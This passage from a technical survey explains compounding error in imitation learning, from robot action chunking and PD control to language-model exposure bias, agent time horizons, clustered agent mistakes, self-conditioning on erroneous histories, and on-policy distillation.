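| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better. On the four Robomimic tasks in the lower rows, a fixed delay achieved only part of chunking's gain, while random delays achieved nearly all of it. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from several earlier observations, which makes it similar to an ensemble of policies with different delays. Combining several chunked networks improved the results further, to 87.6% on Tool Hang and 41.5%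 on Transport.

Tests on a real robot arm produced the same ranking on three tasks, with 50 human demonstrations each. Fixed delays gave only part of the benefit of chunking, while random delays helped as much as chunking or more. These tests used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies could no longer match chunking, perhaps because people revise their movements much less often than that.

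### Experts that remember

The experiments revealed another benefit of chunks and delays. On Libero-90, a person's action was easier to predict from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one. In one task, people reached for a drawer handle, paused, and then pulled. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current observation doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that uses earlier observations can time the pull.

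Such an expert is *non-Markovian*: its actions depend on more than the current state. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across tasks between this dependence and the benefit of chunking. But Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, consider this dependence the main reason chunks help. They changed the expert while keeping the rest of the training the same.

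The main task was to attach a leg to a table in simulation. One scripted expert reacted only to the current and previous states, both of which the learner could observe. A second expert followed the same script but also had plans the learner could not observe, waited up to 16 steps before moving on, and repeated alignment movements a hidden number of times. Each diffusion policy took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions, and executed between 1 and 15 of them before its next observation.

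With the first expert, executing one action at a time worked best, and success fell almost steadily as chunks became longer. With the second expert, or with human demonstrations, chunks of intermediate length worked best. Policies that replanned too often would hover over the table leg or realign it repeatedly without inserting it. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between scripted and human experts.

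Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error in two ways. If compounding error were the main reason long chunks work best, reducing it should make shorter chunks work best instead.

- *More data.* With 100 demonstrations from the first expert, chunks of 4 actions worked best, which suggests that compounding did matter. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the preference for short chunks increased only slightly.
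- *Corrections.* Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, shifted the preference slightly toward shorter chunks for the first expert and not noticeably for the second. The second expert's corrections contained the same hidden pauses and repetitions as its demonstrations.

The conclusion that memory matters more than compounding comes from one task with artificial experts. The experiment also measures which chunk length is best, not how many failures compounding causes. HG-DAgger fixed missed insertions and screwing errors without changing the best chunk length much.

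The more direct test was to give the learner a longer memory. With 200 human demonstrations, policies with two frames of history did best when executing 6 actions at a time, while those with 16 or 20 frames did best with 1 or 2. With 1,000 demonstrations from the second scripted expert, the best policy with long memory succeeded in 93.2% of trials while executing fewer than 4 actions at a time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed 6 at a time. The gain in success is small, but the policy with long memory can react much sooner if something slips. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a small bag, increasing the history from 2 to 8 frames also improved performance and reduced the best chunk length from 8 actions to 2.

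Long histories had caused problems in earlier work because policies learned to repeat their own past actions. Lazzati and colleagues also say that policies given full histories typically perform very poorly, which they attribute to the amount of data these policies need. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, compared with hundreds in most of Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

The Tool Hang result remains the best evidence for compounding, since that expert was deterministic and used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the conflict with their findings. The first is that the training set was small, which makes compounding worse. The second is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs could make the remaining actions appear to depend on more than the current state. Neither paper repeats Tool Hang with a more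 reliable expert, which would test the second explanation.

### Turning actions into symbols

Many large robot models avoid real-valued actions by *quantizing* them, replacing each action with the nearest entry in a finite list. The model can then predict actions the way a language model predicts words, and the log-loss theory applies to its predictions. But the robot executes the listed action instead of the expert's original one, and the difference between the two, the rounding error $\varepsilon_q$, doesn't shrink with more data.

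Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show when rounding errors stay under control. They assume that the system is stable under the expert and that the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state. A learner that is slightly off course then usually picks exactly the same action as it would have picked on course, so most small deviations cause no further error. For experts that act at random, the extra cost is at most of order

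$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+T^{2}\varepsilon_q .$$

No method can guarantee less than the order of $T\,(1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon_q)$ for such experts, or $T\,(1/n+\varepsilon_q)$ for deterministic ones. Dividing a steering range from −1 to 1 into 256 equal bins gives a rounding error of at most 0.004. For $T=100$, ignoring constants, the rounding term is 39 in the upper bound and 0.39 in the lower, so the two bounds are far apart.

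The choice of list also matters. Equal bins limit the rounding error for every possible action. Some systems instead learn a list that gives a low average error on the expert's recorded actions, but two almost identical actions can then be rounded to very different entries. Cao and Xie construct a stable problem in which the average rounding error can be made arbitrarily small, yet the policy loses an amount proportional to $T$, even with unlimited data.

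Cao and Xie also propose a method that reduces the rounding term from $T^2\varepsilon_q$ to $T\varepsilon_q$ without requiring smooth policies. The learner trains a model of the dynamics, uses it to simulate an entire run from the starting state, and executes the simulated actions without observing the real state. This is action chunking with a single chunk as long as the run. The method depends on a stable system and an accurate model, and they suggest using it over shorter stretches.

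### The controller under the policy

Stability also depends on the low-level controller that carries out a policy's commands. Many robot policies output a target position, and a *PD controller* turns it into force. The controller pushes the joint toward the target with a strength set by the *stiffness* $\alpha$, and resists motion with a strength set by the *damping* $\beta$. These two settings are the controller's *gains*.

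Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculates how errors in the target become errors in position. For a single joint and independent random errors of strength $\sigma^2$, the long-run variance of the position is

$$\frac{\sigma^{2}\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

The position variance is $5\sigma^2$ for a stiff, lightly damped joint ($\alpha=100$, $\beta=10$) and $0.625\sigma^2$, an eighth as much, for a soft, heavily damped one ($\alpha=25$, $\beta=20$). Even if the softer settings tripled the policy's squared prediction error, the position variance would still be lower by more than half.

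Seo proves an upper bound on the chance that the robot strays too far from the expert's path at any point in a run. The bound depends on the prediction error multiplied by the controller's amplification, so a policy with a higher held-out error can have the better guarantee if its controller amplifies errors less. This fits earlier experiments by Bronars and colleagues, who found that soft, heavily damped controllers gave cloned policies the highest success rates despite higher held-out error.

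Seo's main calculation treats the errors at different steps as independent and zero on average, but a policy in unfamiliar states can make the same error repeatedly, like the car that avoided shadows. Softer gains reduce the effect of random jitter in the commands, but a controller that follows a wrong target still takes the robot to the wrong place.

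## 2015 to 2026: language models that read their own output

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reads the text so far, gives each possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. The dynamics are trivial because each action just adds one token to the text.

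The first stage of training is behavioral cloning. The model learns, using log loss, to predict each token of human-written text from the author's preceding words. In use, it reads its own words instead, a mismatch researchers call *exposure bias*. A car that has drifted can steer back to the middle of the lane, where its inputs resemble the training data again, but a language model usually can't delete what it has written. Its mistake remains part of every later state, and it can only compensate in the text that follows.

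An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The model writes an action, such as a command or a click. The software carries it out and adds both the action and its result to the text the model reads next. An agent's mistakes can therefore affect its later inputs both through this text and through the files or web pages it has changed.

### Scheduled sampling

Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google proposed an early remedy, *scheduled sampling*, in 2015. At each position during training, the model reads either the recorded previous token or one it has predicted itself, chosen at random. The recorded token is nearly always used at first, and the model's own tokens gradually replace it as training proceeds. The model is still trained to predict the next recorded token. The winning entry in an image-captioning contest that year used the method.

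Ferenc Huszár objected, also in 2015, that this procedure can teach the wrong distribution. Suppose that half of all texts read "red apple" and the other half "green leaf", and that during training the model always reads its own first word instead of the one in the text. When the text is "red apple" and the model has written "green", the target for the second word is still "apple". The model's first word carries no information about the text, so its best prediction is "apple" half the time and "leaf" half the time, whichever first word it wrote. It will write "red leaf" as often as "red apple". If it reads its own word only half the time, a quarter of its phrases will still be wrong, however much data it has. With ordinary next-token training, the model would learn both phrases perfectly.

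DAgger avoids this flaw because the expert responds to the state the learner is actually in. After "green", an expert would answer "leaf". Scheduled sampling has no expert, so it reuses an answer from a different text.

### A success rate that shrinks with every token

Yann LeCun presented a well-known argument against models of this kind in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irreparably off course, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

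$$(1-e)^n .$$

With $e=0.001$, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens succeeds 0.7% of the time.

The formula gives the chance that no mistake has happened yet, a quantity that also appeared in the proof of the quadratic theorem. The error rate in the formula is the same at token 5,000 as at token 1, so errors do not compound in the sense of that theorem.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to argue for optimism in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model with an error rate of $e$ per step can complete $\ln s/\ln(1-e)$ steps with probability $s$. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps if $e$ is 1%, 693 if it is 0.1% and 6,931 if it is 0.01%. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

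Both readings assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that the model never corrects one, and that every error is fatal. The last two assumptions are too strong for agents that can run a test, read the error message and try again.

Agents can now also complete much longer tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the best agent had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

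If an agent writes a million tokens during such a task, the formula gives it an even chance of success only if $e$ is below one in 1.4 million. An agent is unlikely to make mistakes that rarely, so $e$ must be the rate of mistakes it fails to repair. Some value of $e$ will then fit any single success rate, so testing the formula requires checking whether the same $e$ also fits tasks of other lengths.

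### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested that claim on METR's results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task. If the half-life is $h$ minutes, the agent completes a task of $t$ minutes with probability $2^{-t/h}$, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

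This curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, the measured ratio was 0.25. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones across models, so success fell faster on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

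In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord drops the constant failure rate and accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the more flexible curve $\exp(-(t/s)^k)$. The failure rate is constant if $k=1$ and falls during the task if $k<1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 59-minute horizon.

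| Required success rate | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 118 min | 187 min |
| 50% | 59 min | 59 min |
| 80% | 19 min | 9 min |
| 99% | 51 s | 3 s |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, between the two predictions. The data hardly constrain the last row. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long.

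A value of $k$ below 1 may mean that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, or only that tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord had already warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It completes 72% of 10-minute tasks. From that figure, a single constant rate would predict 4% success on 100-minute tasks, but the agent completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

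Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. No curve of either standard shape, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. In METR's data, the attempts in 83% of these sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent, so tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. After allowing for this, Zhao found no model whose failure rate demonstrably falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the estimates suggest a rising rate.

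Even this analysis assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same 24 steps either as a whole task or as the first half of a 48-step task. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the extra numbers in the long task's prompt, which the model needed only for later steps. Early steps may also be harder in METR's longer tasks, but success rates at the end of a task can't show whether they are.

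### Mistakes that come in clusters

Labels for individual steps show errors more directly. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In most of the runs, every step had a human-verified label of right or wrong.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
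| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

The first two rows contradict the assumption of independent errors. If the software-engineering rates held throughout a run, the share of wrong steps would settle at about 4.8%. Independent errors at that rate would leave 25% of 28-step runs without a mistake. Because the errors cluster, the figure is 43%. For a given number of errors, clustering therefore makes the formula $(1-e)^n$ too pessimistic.

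The last row contradicts the assumption that every error is fatal, and the size of the gap depends on the environment. Software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistake in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages caught many of these mistakes. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. In imitation-learning terms, informative feedback lowers the recovery cost.

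Feedback helps only if the agent uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

Mistakes can cluster because some runs are harder than others, even if no mistake causes another. Suppose that 93% of steps belong to easy runs, where 1% of steps are wrong, that 7% belong to hard runs, where half are wrong, and that errors within a run are independent. Pooling the runs gives an error rate of 2.8% after a right step and 40% after a wrong one, almost exactly the software-engineering figures. Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges decide whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, but two judges agreed only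 moderately on this distinction. Testing whether mistakes cause further mistakes requires changing the history while keeping the task the same.

### Rewriting a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns. Its accuracy must therefore have been lower or falling, and the turn-by-turn results showed that it fell.

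Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer or because the model was reading its own mistakes. To separate these causes, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake in the total didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

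Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, an effect of length alone. This decline was smaller in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and increasing model size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors, much as it picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

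Unlike models that answer without reasoning first, Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. They had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than plausible continuations, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the text before each new turn. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Hiding old turns also helped models that don't reason. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results and used a lot of text.

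In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Because hard tasks could explain both the failures and the low success rate, the experimenters paused runs partway and inserted either failed actions that had no effect on the simulated house or neutral turns of the same length.

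| Turns inserted a quarter of the way through | Change with failed actions | Change with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 points | −0.9 points |
| 2 | −5.7 points | −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 points | −5.6 points |

Including the runs paused halfway, failed actions lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text did. Reading about failure did have an effect here, but it was far smaller than the 33-point gap between the natural runs. Most of that gap must have other causes, such as harder tasks, or come from failures accumulating for longer than the experiment tested.

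A model can also carry an old error forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a series of records without reasoning, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's history, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, even though the earlier records and their correct counts were still in the text. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

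### A teacher that scores the student's text

Developers often use *distillation*, in which they train a small model, the *student*, to imitate a larger one, the *teacher*. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the most common method is to fine-tune the student on texts the teacher generated. This is behavioral cloning, with the same gap between the states the teacher reaches and those the student reaches.

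*On-policy distillation* closes the gap by training on text that the student writes:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, for each position, calculates the probability that it would have given to the student's token after the same preceding text. It doesn't write anything.
3. Each token $y_i$ gets the score
$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_i\mid\text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_i\mid\text{text so far})}.$$
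4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54". The student gave "54" a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.01, for a score of −4.1. The student then writes "Wait". It gave that word a probability of 0.05, and the teacher gives it 0.4, for a score of +2.1. The student learns not to write "54", and to stop and reconsider if it does. It would rarely learn the second lesson from the teacher's own texts, because the teacher rarely makes the mistake.

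The sum of the scores, averaged over the student's texts, is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher. This average is at most zero, and equals zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | Teacher | Complete answers |
| DAgger | Student, sometimes with the teacher taking over | The right action in each state |
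| On-policy distillation | Student | A probability for each token the student wrote |

Like DAgger, on-policy distillation covers the states that the student reaches. But DAgger keeps its old data and trains the learner on what it should have done, while on-policy distillation usually uses fresh text and only rates what the student did. Rating is quick because a model can read a text much faster than it can write one. The ratings also don't depend on how the answer ends, so the student can train on unfinished answers, as *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) points out.

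The Qwen team's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models shows how much less compute on-policy distillation can take than reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on teachers' text, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 55.0% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Starting from that fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

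### When the scores teach little

A student can only receive a score for a token that it writes. The consequence is clearest in the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training pushes on a token. Let $p$ be the student's probability for the token, $q$ the teacher's, and $D$ the divergence at that position. The slopes with respect to the token's raw score inside the student are

$$\text{on-policy distillation: } p\Big(\log\frac pq-D\Big)\qquad\qquad\text{teacher's text: } p-q .$$

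Suppose the student has to choose between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of one in a million, while the teacher gives it 0.9. The slope is −0.9 when the student trains on the teacher's text and −0.000016 in on-policy distillation, so the push toward the right token is about 56,000 times weaker in on-policy distillation. *ErrOPD* (2026) discusses this dependence on the student's probability and notes that methods that train on tokens the teacher chose avoid it.

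*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) bases the finding in its title on controlled artificial tasks. One possible reason for the finding is that the teacher scores only text the student wrote. A student that has never encountered a fact is unlikely to write it by chance, but it may already write each of the steps that make up a new skill. The limit may not hold for every kind of teacher, because the paper also cites a method in which students learned new facts from their own text when the teacher was a copy of the student that had read extra information. In practice, developers often fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first, then score the student's own text.

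The teacher can also be a weak point, because it has to judge text unlike its own. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes findings that the teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer. Compounding error would explain this, because the student's mistakes lead to states where the teacher is unreliable too. Several methods for agents therefore shorten the student's runs or let the teacher take some of the turns.

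*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this explanation. The experimenters took states from late in the student's runs, where student and teacher disagreed most, and let the teacher act from there. In every environment, the teacher did better than the student had from the same states, so it could still act well even where its token-by-token scores were poor guides. This weakens the case for keeping students close to states the teacher would reach itself, and suggests using the teacher for more than rating single tokens.

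Theory supports on-policy distillation mainly in certain conditions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that the method is optimal when the teacher's feedback is noisy. A small student also usually can't match a large teacher exactly, and interaction with an expert has the clearest advantage over recordings in such misspecified problems.

### A teacher that rewrites failed steps

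Companies that sell access to the strongest models generally don't reveal the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, therefore use only the teacher's text. Their method, WebKD, trains small agents that operate a web browser:

1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's successful runs.
2. Let the student attempt the training tasks and collect its failures.
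3. Ask the teacher to find the first mistake in each failed run.
4. From that step to the end of the run, have the teacher rewrite everything the student wrote, looking at the same page that the student saw.
5. Train the student on the rewritten steps, with most weight on the actions and on the reasoning that makes those actions more likely.

As in DAgger, the corrections are never carried out, so the student itself reached every page in the training data. DAgger would correct only the action, but a web agent also writes down its reasoning, a plan and notes, which it rereads at later steps because it can no longer see the earlier pages. Correcting only a click would leave a false note in place to cause the next mistake.

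The table gives success rates for a student with 4 billion parameters on tasks from TimeWarp, a set of simulated websites. The teacher, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 70.9% of the tasks.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Cloning the teacher's actions only | 9.7% |
| Cloning everything the teacher wrote | 29.8% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 30.4% |
| Teacher takes over after the mistake and finishes the run | 25.6% |
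| WebKD | 41.1% |

In the fifth row, the teacher's first correction starts from a state that the student reached, but the teacher reached all later states itself. This method did no better than plain cloning, although with another student, based on Google's Gemma 4, it beat cloning by five points and came second to WebKD.

The wording of the corrections mattered almost as much as where they were placed. The teacher was shown samples of the student's writing and imitated its style. When the teacher wrote in its own style instead, the success rate fell from 41.1% to 33.0%. The teacher's usual phrasing is so different from the student's that most of the training loss came from the wording of the reasoning, and only a few percent from the corrected actions.

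WebKD makes one request to the teacher for each failed run and another for each step it rewrites. Its results also depend on which teacher is used, and with Claude Opus 5 as the editor, the student reached 33.3%. On live websites, no student scored above 8% with any method, and most of WebKD's gains there were on easy tasks, which take fewer steps.
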